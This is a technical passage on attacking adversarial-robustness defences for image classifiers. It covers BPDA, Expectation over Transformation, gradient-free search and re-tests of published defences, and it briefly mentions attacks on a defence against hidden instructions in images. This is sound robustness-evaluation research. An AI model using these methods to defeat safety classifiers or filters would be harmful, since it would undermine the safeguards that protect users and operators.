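$$\tau(x)_k = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } x > k/l,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

With ten levels, a pixel value of 0.66 exceeds the six thresholds from 0.1 to 0.6 and becomes 1111110000. The designers wanted to break up the nearly linear behaviour of neural networks, which some researchers blame for adversarial examples. The encoding also shatters the gradient, because raising the pixel from 0.66 to 0.69 changes no bits, while raising it to 0.71 switches on the seventh.

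Athalye and colleagues replaced the jump at each threshold with a ramp:

$$\hat\tau(x)_k = \min(\max(x - k/l,\, 0),\, 1).$$

For a pixel value of 0.66, the ten entries are 0.56, 0.46, 0.36, 0.26, 0.16, 0.06 and four zeros. Rounding each entry up recovers the real code. (Their paper prints the formula with rounding down, which would turn all ten entries into 0.) The ramp has slope 1 above its threshold and slope 0 below it, so the approximate derivative for the pixel is a sum over the bits that are on:

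$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial x} \approx \sum_{k\,:\,x > k/l} \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial \tau_k} .$$

This is a rough guide, because at 0.66 the sum leaves out the seventh bit, which is the next to change if the pixel gets brighter. Errors of this kind are why BPDA often needs more iterations than ordinary PGD. Even so, attacking with the approximation reduced a thermometer-encoded network's accuracy to 0%, compared with 50% on the same set under an attack that the defence's designers had built for the discrete codes.

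BPDA uses the stand-in only on the backward pass. The forward pass has to run the real defence because that determines where the attacker measures the classifier's gradient. If an attacker replaced a denoiser with the identity on both passes, they would be attacking the undefended classifier, and the denoiser might later remove the perturbation they found. With the real denoiser on the forward pass, the attacker measures the gradient at the cleaned image, so the attack keeps adjusting the perturbation until some change survives the cleaning.

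For thermometer encoding, the ramp would also produce values unlike the 0s and 1s the network was trained on, so the network's scores on a string such as 0.56, 0.46, 0.36 are a poor guide to its behaviour on real codes. Athalye and colleagues found that the attack on thermometer encoding was many times less effective when it used the stand-in on both passes instead of only the backward pass. The attack failed completely when they did the same against PixelDefend, which uses a generative model to move an image towards more probable ones before classifying it.

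### When the stand-in is poor

A stand-in can match a component's output fairly well and still give bad gradients. The clearest evidence comes from *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner, 2022), a study of BaRT, which defends a model by applying a random sequence of image transformations such as crops, blurs and JPEG compression. BaRT's developers had tested it with BPDA, training a small neural network to imitate each transformation. Sitawarin and colleagues rebuilt the defence, since the developers could not release the original code, and ran the same attack with different gradients. They measured accuracy under 40 steps of PGD on Imagenette, a ten-class photograph dataset, with an $L_\infty$ radius of 16/255.

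| Gradient used for the transformations | All 26 transformations | Only the 21 differentiable ones |
|---|---|---|
| Learned stand-in for most, identity for a few | 52.32% | 65.28% |
| Identity for all | 36.49% | 41.25% |
| Exact where it exists, learned stand-in elsewhere | 25.24% | – |
| Exact for all | – | 26.06% |

Attacks that used the trained stand-ins did worse than attacks that treated the transformations as if they did nothing. Sitawarin and colleagues suggest several reasons. Each output pixel of a stand-in network depends only on input pixels within about 11 pixels of it, whereas a crop can move image content much further across an image 224 pixels wide. The networks were also trained on unaltered images, but during the attack they receive images that earlier transformations have changed. Because the gradient passes through several stand-ins in a row, one bad approximation can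 ruin the result.

These results undercut the claim in Mucsányi and colleagues' textbook that BaRT was one of the best defences of 2023 because of its enormous number of possible transformation sequences. The textbook relies on the original evaluation, which used the learned stand-ins.

When an attack fails using a smooth stand-in for a non-differentiable step, the failure is only weak evidence that the defence is robust. *Localize and Neutralize* (2026) proposes a defence for models that read images. It finds the image pieces most likely to carry hidden instructions and masks the top $k$ of them. The paper tests an attack that replaces this hard selection with a smooth sigmoid, but the optimisation became unstable and the attack failed. Other attacks in the paper that took the masking into account did raise the success rate, so the sigmoid attack failed at least partly because of the choice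 of stand-in.

### Stochastic gradients and Expectation over Transformation

Some defences make random choices each time they classify an input. Stochastic activation pruning switches off randomly chosen neurons in every layer. Another defence rescales a 299-pixel-wide image to a random width from 299 to 330 pixels, then places it at a random position in a 331-pixel-wide frame of zeros. There are 12,528 possible combinations of size and position.

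A single run of a randomised defence gives the gradient for only one random choice. A step along that gradient raises the loss for that choice, but the next run uses a different one, so the steps partly cancel. PGD with one sample per step therefore has trouble finding images that the model gets wrong under nearly every choice, even if the allowed set contains them.

Expectation over Transformation aims at the average loss. Let $t$ be a transformation that the defence draws at random. Then

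$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_t\big[\ell(f(t(x)), y)\big] = \mathbb{E}_t\big[\nabla_x\, \ell(f(t(x)), y)\big] \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla_x\, \ell(f(t_i(x)), y).$$

If there are finitely many transformations, the expectation is a weighted sum, and the equality holds because the derivative of a sum is the sum of the derivatives. For continuous distributions, the equality also requires the function to be smooth enough. The approximation on the right replaces the full average with an average over $n$ fresh draws at every step.

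The attacker simulates the defence's transformations but does not apply them to the image they submit. If a transformation is also non-differentiable, the attacker can use BPDA in each term of the sum.

The developers of the random-resizing defence dismissed attacking many random patterns at once as computationally impossible. Their strongest test used a fixed group of 21 patterns, and Athalye and colleagues found that the resulting images were overfitted to that group. EOT avoids this by drawing new patterns at each step, without ever having to go through all 12,528 patterns. For stochastic activation pruning, 10 draws per step gave useful gradients, although Athalye and colleagues also had to fix divisions by numbers close to zero that made the gradients explode.

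A randomised model can classify the same image correctly on one run and incorrectly on the next, so the evaluator has to define a successful attack. For these two defences, Athalye and colleagues also report results under a strict definition, in which an attack succeeds only if the model is wrong on all ten runs.

The more the gradient varies between random draws, the more draws an attack needs at each step. Suppose that for some pixel the derivative is +1 in 60% of draws and −1 in 40%, so the attack should increase the pixel's value. PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so with one draw it moves the pixel the right way 60% of the time. Averaging 25 draws raises this to about 85%, and averaging 101 raises it to about 98%. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) studied a defence that classifies several noisy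 copies of an image at different resolutions. They plotted its loss around an image and found many spikes, most of which disappeared once they fixed the random choices. Their attack kept improving up to about 100 draws per step and showed no consistent gain after that.

More draws do not help much if the loss is badly chosen. Standard EOT computes a loss for each transformed copy and then averages the losses. Sitawarin and colleagues first averaged the class scores over the copies and then computed a single loss:

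$$\max_{j \ne y} F_j - F_y, \qquad F = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} z(t_i(x)).$$

This better matches the defence, which averages over copies before picking a class, and the resulting gradients varied less from draw to draw. They also changed the optimiser to combine several momentum terms and gave more weight to gradients that pass through the network's skip connections. On a version of the defence that they had tuned for robustness, standard EOT reduced accuracy on Imagenette to 70.79%, while their attack reduced it to 6.34%. With the new optimiser but not the new loss, accuracy fell only to 23%, and with the new loss but no momentum, it fell only to 51%. Their attack was slow, needing more than a thousand iterations before accuracy levelled off.

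AutoAttack combined with EOT left the same model with 85.46% accuracy, barely below its accuracy without an attack. Sitawarin and colleagues note that AutoAttack usually stops attacking an image after the first misclassification. On a randomised model, that misclassification may be due to chance.

Averaging the results of repeated queries removes only random error. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) describes a defence that shifts the returned scores in a consistent direction, which averaging cannot cancel, to mislead attackers who see only those scores. The defence withstood EOT and one other adaptive attack in the paper's tests, but the paper notes that these tests do not prove the shift was the reason.

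### Vanishing and exploding gradients

Some preprocessors run an optimisation loop on every input, feeding the output of each round into the next, so the Jacobian of the whole loop is the product of the Jacobians of its rounds. If each of 100 rounds shrinks the gradient by a tenth, about 0.003% of it remains, and if each enlarges it by a tenth, it grows almost 14,000 times. Either way, the gradient that reaches the input gives PGD little useful direction. The loop's output may still be ordinary, and the classifier may still misclassify it.

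Defense-GAN, a defence for handwritten digits, uses a generator $G$, a network trained to turn a vector of random numbers $z$ into a realistic image. Given an input $x$, the defence runs gradient descent from several starting points to find the $z$ whose image $G(z)$ is closest to $x$, then classifies that image instead of $x$. Its developers attacked it by differentiating through all the descent steps. Even with no limit on the size of the perturbation, the attack fooled their weakest model only 30% of the time, which suggests that the gradients were broken.

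Reparameterisation removes the loop from the calculation. The attacker looks for a differentiable function $h$ whose outputs the preprocessor leaves unchanged:

$$g(h(z)) = h(z) \quad \text{for all } z.$$

For such inputs, $f(g(h(z))) = f(h(z))$. The attacker can search over $z$ and differentiate only through $h$ and the classifier. For Defense-GAN, the natural choice of $h$ is the generator itself, because an image that $G$ produces is already its own closest match. Athalye and colleagues solved

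$$\min_z\; \|G(z) - x\|_2^2 + c \cdot a(G(z)),$$

where $a$ is small when the classifier is wrong and $c$ balances the two aims. They started from the generated image closest to $x$ and ran 50,000 steps, which took less than a minute per image. The search always succeeded, with an average distortion about one and a half times what it took to fool the undefended classifier.

Yet these images did not fool Defense-GAN as implemented. The argument relies on the preprocessor finding the closest generated image exactly, but the real one finds only an approximation. When given an image that $G$ had produced, it returned a different one, so $g(h(z)) = h(z)$ did not hold. Athalye and colleagues therefore used BPDA instead, which succeeded on 45% of images.

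Reparameterisation also searches only the members of the perturbation set that $h$ can produce. If it fails, adversarial examples may still exist elsewhere in the set.

BPDA can bypass a loop too, by treating the whole loop as the identity. This worked well on PixelDefend but has done much worse on purifiers based on diffusion models. Such a purifier adds random noise to the image and then removes it over many denoising steps, in the hope that the perturbation disappears with the noise. Differentiating through all the steps takes a lot of memory. *Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification* (2025) needed up to 25 GB to track just five steps.

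Researchers have tried several ways round the memory problem:

- *The adjoint method.* *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022), which introduced a purifier called DiffPure, obtained the gradient by solving a second differential equation instead of storing every step. The answer is exact in theory but depends on the accuracy of the numerical solver.
- *A shorter loop.* Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, removed the same total amount of noise in fewer steps and differentiated through those. This stand-in imitates what the purifier does, which the identity does not.
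- *Gradient checkpointing.* The computer stores only some of the intermediate results and recomputes the others when it needs them. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) used this to get the exact gradient of the full process, at the cost of more computing time.

Measured accuracy depends heavily on how the attack computes gradients. On CIFAR-10 with a radius of 8/255, Lee and Kim used PGD and EOT to attack DiffPure and measured 74.38% accuracy with adjoint gradients and 46.84% with the shorter loop. For another purifier, GDMP, accuracy was 75.59% when the attack treated the loop as the identity and 24.06% when it used the shorter loop. *ADBM* (2024) argues that even these improved attacks were too weak, because the shorter loop does not give the full gradient and an earlier attack with checkpointing used too few steps or random draws.

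The identity approximation remains popular because it takes little compute. *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2025) includes a test that treats the whole purifier as the identity, and acknowledges that this ignores the purifier's effect on the gradient. Given Lee and Kim's results, high accuracy under such a test is weak evidence of robustness.

### Searches that need no gradient through the defence

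An attacker who can't differentiate through the defence can fall back on the black-box method of estimating the gradient from the model's answers. Uesato and colleagues used a version called SPSA (simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation). It draws random directions $v_1, \dots, v_n$, each with an entry of +1 or −1 for every pixel value, and estimates the gradient of an attack objective $J$ as

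$$\hat g = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{J(x_t + \delta v_i) - J(x_t - \delta v_i)}{2\delta}\; v_i .$$

This works because, for small $\delta$ and smooth $J$, the fraction is approximately the sum of $v_{i,k}\,\partial J/\partial x_k$ over all pixel values $k$. Since $v_{i,j}^2 = 1$, multiplying the fraction by $v_{i,j}$ gives $\partial J/\partial x_j$ plus terms that average to zero because their signs are random.

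With a non-differentiable defence, the attacker chooses $\delta$ large enough for some values to cross a jump. This gives a usable difference even when the function is a staircase, whose derivative is zero between jumps. Uesato and colleagues used the margin as $J$, moved against the estimated gradient, and projected the image back into the perturbation set after each step. They broke JPEG compression and PixelDefend this way, without a differentiable stand-in for either defence.

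Gradient-free search requires the attacker to run the model many times. Suppose that $J$ is equally sensitive to all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image. A single random direction then estimates each derivative with a typical error about 55 times as large as the derivative. Reducing the error to the size of the derivative takes roughly 3,000 directions, or 6,000 runs of the model. Attacks can succeed with rougher estimates, since errors also cancel over many steps, but Uesato and colleagues still describe gradient-free search as orders of magnitude less efficient than gradient search. When the defence is slow to run, as PixelDefend is, a longer search might find adversarial examples that the attacker lacked the computing time to look for.

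Decision-based attacks need even less information, using only the predicted class. They typically start from an image that the model puts in a different class from the original, such as a photograph of something else, and move it towards the original while checking that the predicted class stays wrong. Masked gradients do not affect these attacks. Tramèr and colleagues found that decision-based attacks, and black-box attacks that use the model's scores, sometimes succeed where a loss is hard to differentiate.

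Decision-based attacks can also be weaker than gradient-based ones. *Efficient Adversarial Malware Defense via Trust-Based Raw Override and Confidence-Adaptive Bit-Depth Reduction* (2025) tested its own malware detector, which rounds its input features. HopSkipJump, a decision-based attack, succeeded 18.7% of the time and averaged 1,923 queries, while BPDA with EOT succeeded 31.5% of the time and averaged 38. The paper takes the consistency across attacks as a sign of genuine robustness. But it stopped HopSkipJump after 3,000 queries, which may partly explain that attack's low success rate.

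Transfer attacks also avoid the defence's gradients, but their success depends on how similar the substitute model is to the defended one. Uesato and colleagues report a weak transfer attack on a defence that cleaned images with a neural network before classifying them. The defence's developers tested it with adversarial examples made for the classifier alone, and it kept 75% accuracy. The cleaning network was fully differentiable, so Uesato and colleagues ran PGD through both networks together and reduced accuracy to 0%.

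A better source of adversarial examples is a copy of the defence that replaces only the part that obstructs gradient search. Zhang and colleagues studied a multi-resolution defence that combines class scores from several layers with an operation called CrossMax. It subtracts the largest score in each layer, then the largest remaining score for each class, and returns the third-highest value for each class. A small change to the input can alter which layer supplies that value. When Zhang and colleagues replaced CrossMax with a plain average, the model became much easier to attack. CrossMax could have been making the model robust or hiding adversarial examples, so they tested the images they had found on the real defence. Its accuracy fell by about a third, which showed that at least part of its apparent robustness came from hiding adversarial examples.

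This attack left CrossMax out of both the forward and backward passes. The same approach had worked badly against thermometer encoding and PixelDefend, but here it did better than attacking the real defence directly. Keeping the true function on the forward pass is therefore a sound default, but a substitute can replace it when the substitute model and the real one share enough of their mistakes.

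### Keeping the altered input inside the set

Some of these searches leave the perturbation set along the way. A decision-based attack starts outside it, and SPSA may probe points slightly beyond its edge. One of the attacks by Zhang and colleagues began with three times the allowed radius, then used twice the radius, and used the correct radius only for the last 40% of its steps. The wider search makes it easier to find a promising direction. The threat model stays the same as long as the image the attacker finally submits lies in $S(x)$. Attacks that use reparameterisation also need to check this, because they penalise distance from the original without strictly limiting it.

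The check can go wrong, as it did in an earlier version of the report by Zhang and colleagues. They ran several attacks in sequence and measured the $L_\infty$ limit for each from the previous attack's output instead of from the original image. A pixel could therefore move by up to $k$ times 8/255 after $k$ stages. The published perturbations were up to ten times too large, so the results did not show whether the defence worked within its claimed limit. Stanislav Fort, one of the defence's developers, found the bug.

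For the corrected version, one script saved the finished images to disk, and a separate script compared them with the originals and ran the unmodified defence on them. With every image back inside the ball, the attack still reduced CIFAR-10 accuracy to about 11%, compared with 62% under AutoAttack.

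## Defences broken inside their own perturbation set

Researchers have used these attack methods to re-test published defences within the perturbation sets their developers chose. The best-known early example is the study in which Athalye and colleagues introduced BPDA. They examined the nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018 that claimed white-box robustness without proof. They excluded two defences with certificates and one that claimed only black-box robustness. Seven of the nine relied on obfuscated gradients. The new attacks defeated six of these seven completely and one, Defense-GAN, partly, each under the threat model in its developers' paper.

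The table gives accuracy under attack. A dash marks a defence for which Athalye and colleagues quote no claimed accuracy at this limit.

| Defence | Data and distance limit | Developers' evaluation | Re-measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10, $L_\infty$ 0.031 | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | CIFAR-10, $L_\infty$ 0.031 | 80% | 30% |
| Input transformations | ImageNet, normalised $L_2$ 0.01 | over 60% | 0% |
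| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet, $L_\infty$ 0.031 | 32.8% | 0% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | CIFAR-10, $L_\infty$ 0.031 | – | 0% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10, $L_\infty$ 0.031 | 46% | 9% |
| Nearest-neighbour detector | CIFAR-10, $L_\infty$ 0.031 | – | 5% |
| Defense-GAN | MNIST, normalised $L_2$ 0.005 | – | 55% |
| Adversarial training | CIFAR-10, $L_\infty$ 0.031 | 45.8% | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | CIFAR-10, $L_\infty$ 0.015 | 16% | 15% |

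Several of the original evaluations used only a weak attack because the developers thought a stronger one was impractical. PixelDefend's developers dismissed attacks on the whole system, citing vanishing gradients and the amount of computation required. The evaluation of stochastic activation pruning used only a single gradient step, computed from one random draw.

The input transformations included image quilting, which rebuilds a picture from small pieces of clean images. Its developers could not make white-box attacks work and attributed this largely to the attacker not knowing the random choices. EOT works without that knowledge, and combined with BPDA it made the classifier output the attacker's chosen class every time. The developers told Athalye and colleagues that the defence might be stronger against an attacker with incomplete information about the quilting process. That may be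 true, but it would be a claim under a narrower threat model. The developers of the nearest-neighbour detector also replied that they had never intended it as a defence, but their paper had presented the failure of their own adaptive attack as evidence that the detector was hard to evade.

Adversarial training kept its claimed accuracy when re-tested. The attacks of Athalye and colleagues left it with 47% accuracy, slightly more than the 45.8% that Mądry and colleagues had measured with 20 steps of PGD. Cascade adversarial training, which adds examples made against an earlier model to the training data, also kept its claimed accuracy, but that was only 16% at half the usual radius, where ordinary adversarial training reaches over 70%. The cascade method's developers had already run a strong attack and reported the poor result, so there was little for a re-test to correct.

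### Adversarial training against a weak attack

Adding thermometer encoding to adversarial training made the model less robust. On re-testing, the combination scored 30%, compared with 47% for adversarial training alone.

PGD cannot run directly on thermometer codes, so the developers trained on images from their own attack for discrete codes, logit-space projected gradient ascent (LS-PGA), using seven steps per image. LS-PGA was weak because it missed existing adversarial examples for about half the images. On the network without adversarial training, it left 50% accuracy, while BPDA left 0% (and 1% at half the radius).

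Training therefore lowered the loss on the images that LS-PGA could find, but not on many others in the ball where the loss was higher. Athalye and colleagues reproduced the 80% accuracy when they attacked the trained network with LS-PGA, but measured 30% with BPDA.

The developers' own paper contained evidence that 80% was too high an estimate of robust accuracy. They had also tried a transfer attack, using images built against an ordinary adversarially trained network, and it reduced accuracy to 67%. Robust accuracy could therefore be no higher than 67%, regardless of the white-box result.

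### k-Winners-Take-All

Two years later, a defence appeared whose developers obstructed gradients on purpose. k-Winners-Take-All replaces the ReLU with an activation function that acts on a whole layer at once. If $u$ is the vector of a layer's values, the function is

$$\phi_k(u)_j = \begin{cases} u_j & \text{if } u_j \text{ is among the } k \text{ largest entries of } u,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

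The number $k$ is a fixed fraction $\gamma$ of the layer's size. With $\gamma = 0.1$, a layer of 1,000 values keeps its 100 largest, and a small change to the input can alter which values are kept. The developers wrote that the function "purposely invalidates the neural network model's gradient". Tramèr and colleagues chose to study it because a defence that worked this way would contradict the common view that gradient masking is a fundamental flaw.

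The developers claimed 13.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10 for a normally trained ResNet-18 and 50.0% for an adversarially trained one, at an $L_\infty$ radius of 8/255. Their gradient attacks ran for only 20 to 40 steps without restarts, and some minimised $L_2$ distance although the claim was about $L_\infty$. To rule out masking, the developers used transfer attacks from an independently trained copy of the network, which they called the strongest kind of black-box attack. Tramèr and colleagues disagree because two networks with the same architecture but different starting weights can have very different internal representations. Even the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half the time, so they can rarely refute a claim of 50% accuracy or less.

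The developers ran no attack that queries the model for its scores or decisions. They assumed that gradient attacks are always at least as strong as black-box attacks, which is false for a function with many jumps.

Tramèr and colleagues first ran PGD for 400 steps. The loss fluctuated wildly and did not reliably move in the attacker's favour, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples by chance. They then plotted the margin between the correct class and the highest-scoring wrong class along a random direction. Even when the input changed by no more than 0.1%, the margin stayed flat for stretches and then jumped suddenly.

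A one-dimensional example shows how the gradient of such a function can mislead an attacker. Suppose the loss consists of pieces 0.001 wide. Within each piece it falls by 0.1, and at each boundary it jumps up by 0.3. The gradient is −100 everywhere it exists, so an attacker who follows it to raise the loss moves left. But the loss rises by a net 0.2 per piece from left to right, an overall slope of +200. Averaging the gradient over many nearby points still gives −100. Measuring the slope between two points, 0.03 to either side of the current input, gives about +200 because the difference in loss includes the jumps.

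In many dimensions, SPSA makes such comparisons along random directions. Tramèr and colleagues used 20,000 random perturbations per step, drawn from Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 8/255, equal to the permitted radius. They describe the attack as a black-box search that estimates gradients from finite differences, but the formula in their paper averages ordinary gradients at the perturbed points. These two quantities differ when the function has jumps.

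After 100 steps, the normally trained network had 0% accuracy and the adversarially trained one had 0.16%. The attack took two million model evaluations per image, but the threat model set no limit on computation.

The second figure is a more extreme case of the thermometer result. An ordinary ResNet-18 with adversarial training keeps over 40% accuracy at the same radius. With k-Winners-Take-All, the training attack presumably had to work with the same jagged loss as the developers' test attack, so it produced poor training images and the network learned almost no robustness.

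### Adaptive attacks borrowed from earlier defences

k-Winners-Take-All was one of thirteen defences in the 2020 study by Tramèr and colleagues, all from ICLR, ICML or NeurIPS, the main machine-learning conferences. By then most developers tested their defences against attacks they called adaptive. Tramèr and colleagues nonetheless reduced the accuracy of all thirteen, using only known techniques. They picked defences that illustrated different ideas, so the result does not estimate how many published defences would fail. They did report every defence they had initially selected, including the ones that kept some robustness.

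These are the CIFAR-10 results that allow a direct comparison at the same radius.

| Defence | $L_\infty$ radius | Earlier attack | Attack by Tramèr and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble with error-correcting codes | 0.031 | 57% | under 5% |
| Ensemble trained for diversity | 0.01 | 48.4% | 0% |
| Max-Mahalanobis loss | 0.031 | 24% | under 0.5% |
| ME-Net | 8/255 | 35% | 15% |
| ME-Net with adversarial training | 8/255 | 50% | 32% |
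| Mixup inference | 8/255 | about 57% | 43.9% |
| Adversarially trained detectors with a separate classifier | 8/255 | 30% | 11% |
| Adversarially trained detectors alone | 8/255 | 55% | 37% |

Many of the original evaluations reused an attack that had broken an earlier defence, with no check that it suited the new one. ME-Net deletes random pixels and reconstructs the image by matrix estimation, which is not differentiable. The original evaluation appropriately used BPDA for that step, but dealt with the randomness only by restarting the attack. Adding EOT, with 40 random masks per step, reduced accuracy from 35% to 15%. The accuracy of the adversarially trained version of ME-Net fell to 32%, again below adversarial training alone, probably because its training images came from BPDA without EOT.

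Tramèr and colleagues also found evidence that some of ME-Net's robustness was real. When they removed the preprocessing and attacked only the underlying classifier, they could not reduce its accuracy below 10%, even though it had not been trained on adversarial examples.

A detector that compares a classifier's scores with and without random noise needed a new objective as well as EOT. Let $z(x)_i$ be the score of class $i$, let $y$ here be the predicted class, and let $\delta$ be the noise. The detector rejects an input when, for some other class $i$, the following sum exceeds a threshold:

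$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\delta\big[z(x+\delta)_i - z(x+\delta)_y\big]}_{\text{high if noise changes the prediction}} + \underbrace{z(x)_y - z(x)_i}_{\text{high if the model is very confident}} .$$

Attacks that minimise the perturbation stop just past the decision boundary, where noise easily changes the prediction, so the first term is high. PGD goes far past the boundary and produces abnormally high confidence, so the second term is high. The developers had tried PGD with EOT, which made the examples stable under noise but left their confidence abnormally high, so the detector still flagged most of them.

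Tramèr and colleagues instead picked an ordinary image $x_t$ of another class and minimised $\|z(x') - z(x_t)\|_2^2$, so that the altered image $x'$ would get the same scores as $x_t$. With one source of noise, the detector caught 17% of these examples. Applying EOT to this objective reduced the detection rate to 0%, below the rate at which the detector rejects clean images. The developers had claimed 71.4%.

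Other defences failed when the attack's settings were changed. The ensemble trained for diversity had no mechanism that obviously hides gradients, and its developers had tested it against a long list of attacks. Three of these were close variants of PGD and ran for only ten steps. Tripling the step size reduced accuracy from 48% to 26%. Running 250 steps reduced it to 10%, and repeating the attack three times reduced it to 7%. A different kind of attack, which starts from a misclassified image and moves along the decision boundary, found adversarial examples for the remaining images.

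The error-correcting ensemble had a numerical fault that made its gradients unstable. Each of its networks answers a different yes-or-no question, and the answers together form a code for the class. To combine them, the program took the logarithm of probabilities it had just computed with an exponential. These redundant operations destabilised the gradients without changing the mathematical result. The developers reported that accuracy fell to nearly 40% at an $L_\infty$ radius of 0.5, and took this fall as evidence against gradient masking. But at that radius an attacker can turn every image into the same grey square, so robust accuracy on ten balanced classes cannot exceed 10%. At a radius of 0.031, removing the redundant operations and using a margin loss reduced accuracy to below 20%, and adding restarts and targeted attacks reduced it to below 5%.

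Work on the idea continued after this break. Philippon and Gagné (2023), in *Improved Robustness Against Adaptive Attacks With Ensembles and Error-Correcting Output Codes*, examined why the earlier versions had limited robustness, changed the architecture and tested it against adaptive attacks. They report that these ensembles do better than ordinary ensembles of convolutional networks, and that a form of adversarial training designed for them helps further.

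Tramèr and colleagues initially expected the adversarially trained detectors to resist attack. The defence has one detector per class and can be used without a separate classifier. The developers attacked this version by raising the score of the most confident wrong detector. Their attack could do this while raising the correct detector's score by the same amount, which leaves the prediction unchanged. Tramèr and colleagues instead targeted each wrong class in turn and raised its score relative to the others. This reduced accuracy from 55% to 37%, and doubling the number of steps and adding restarts lowered it by only another 1%. They argue that much lower accuracy is unlikely, given this small further drop and the defence's simple design, but note that the evidence is only empirical.

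Mixup inference blends the input with other images before classifying it. It scored 43.9% under the new attack, compared with 42.5% for the same adversarially trained network without blending. Most of the remaining robustness therefore came from the underlying network.

Tramèr and colleagues broke two of the defences with almost no new work. One of them filtered images with a Fourier-type transform to resist attackers who change a limited number of pixels. Its developers had tested it by building adversarial examples against the classifier without the filter, then checking whether the filter removed them. Because the filter was already differentiable, Tramèr and colleagues could run an existing attack through it. The attack needed to change a median of 14.8 pixels on MNIST, about the same as for an undefended network. The developers had claimed over 75% accuracy against 55 changed pixels,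 although 25 can be enough to alter which digit a person sees.

EMPIR combines three networks of different numerical precision by majority vote. Its reported accuracy was 13.5% at an $L_\infty$ radius of 0.1. PGD on the simple average of the three networks' probabilities reduced accuracy to 1.5% at a radius of 0.031. The smaller ball lies inside the larger one, so accuracy at 0.1 is also at most 1.5%.

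The remaining three defences failed too. A generative classifier combined several scores, but only one differed much between classes. On CIFAR-10, an attack that matched the features of an image from another class always succeeded. A detector for altered speech recordings checked whether the transcript of the first part agreed with the transcript of the whole. Attackers could evade it with a median distortion of 46, compared with 41 without the detector. The last defence, also a detector, used a version of PGD that followed the gradient itself instead of its sign. When the model is confident, the cross-entropy gradient can be 0.00001 or smaller, so this version barely changes the input. The defence's developers told Tramèr and colleagues that they had left out the sign intentionally.

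Tramèr and colleagues contacted the developers of every defence before publication. All but one group, which did not reply, acknowledged that the attacks worked.

### Ensemble everything everywhere

The most prominent recent case is the multi-resolution defence whose CrossMax operation hid adversarial examples. *Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) reported that, without adversarial training, the defence had about 72% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, under AutoAttack at radius 8/255. The CIFAR-10 result was comparable with the top three models on the *RobustBench* leaderboard, and the CIFAR-100 result was five percentage points above the best model.

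Their design had a plausible rationale. The network receives each image at four resolutions, with random noise and shifts that loosely imitate the small movements of the human eye. They also found that when an attack makes the full network classify a dog as a car, most intermediate layers still predict a dog. CrossMax combines the layers' predictions so that no single overconfident layer can determine the result. They took this idea from Vickrey auctions, in which the winner pays the second-highest bid. As further evidence, they showed that optimising an image against the model produced recognisable features of the target class. They hypothesised that a model whose adversarial perturbations look meaningful to people will also be robust.

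Zhang and colleagues trained the defence with the released code and attacked 100 test images, averaging over ten runs. The rows from PGD to the last tuning step are cumulative.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Transfer from a copy without CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| EOT | 27.5% | 19.5% |
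| More random draws, a margin loss and other tuning | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Best result per image, with a second adapted attack | 10.9% | 13.6% |

Plain PGD with many steps already did better than AutoAttack, probably because the extra steps helped average out the randomness. The largest single drop on CIFAR-10 came from removing CrossMax. The results also count against the hypothesis about meaningful perturbations, since the model's perturbations were meaningful and it was still far from robust. Tramèr and colleagues had seen the same with ME-Net, whose classifier had interpretable gradients but only modest robustness.

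Fort replied to the first version of this study in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025). He found that its perturbations reached 160/255, twenty times the permitted limit, and wrote that the defence keeps "non-trivial robustness" against attacks that stay within that limit. The corrected figures fit that description, because an ordinary network would score close to 0%, but they are far below the original claim of 72%.

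Fort also argued that properly bounded attacks on such models often match human perception, and that researchers should reconsider how they measure robustness. Zhang and colleagues agree that some perturbations are interpretable, such as one that turns a cat into a dog, but say that others are not. They magnified the perturbations to display them. A meaningful perturbation would excuse the model's error only if people saw the altered image itself as the new class.

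Fort and Lakshminarayanan also reported about 78% on CIFAR-10 and 51% on CIFAR-100 with adversarial training added. They did not release those models or the training code, so Zhang and colleagues attacked only the version without adversarial training, and these results remain untested.

### Other results since 2024

Gradient masking can occur in a fully differentiable model, without rounding, randomness or an optimisation loop. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) describes severe masking in such a model, which has an ordinary convolutional network in front of the classifier. The same study found AutoAttack very effective against a randomised ensemble that standard PGD without EOT failed to break. However, AutoAttack did worse than plain PGD against the defence of Fort and Lakshminarayanan. Knowing that a defence is randomised is therefore not enough to predict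 which standard attack will work.

*Keep It Real* (2025) tested defences that compress and reconstruct an image before classifying it. With one compression model, Hyperprior, accuracy was 78.84% under white-box PGD and 48.76% under a black-box version. It was 10.94% under BPDA with the identity as the stand-in, and 0.98% with a trained network as the stand-in. The trained network made the attack stronger than the identity did, whereas Sitawarin and colleagues found the reverse for random transformations.

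Other compression models in the study, designed to produce realistic reconstructions, lost only a little accuracy under the adaptive attacks. Against them, PGD with the true gradients was usually the strongest attack or close to it, as expected if the gradients are informative. But at the larger radius of 16/255, BPDA sometimes did better than the true gradients, which suggests that some masking remains. These results are better evidence of robustness than Hyperprior's 78.84%, but they still depend on the attacks tried.

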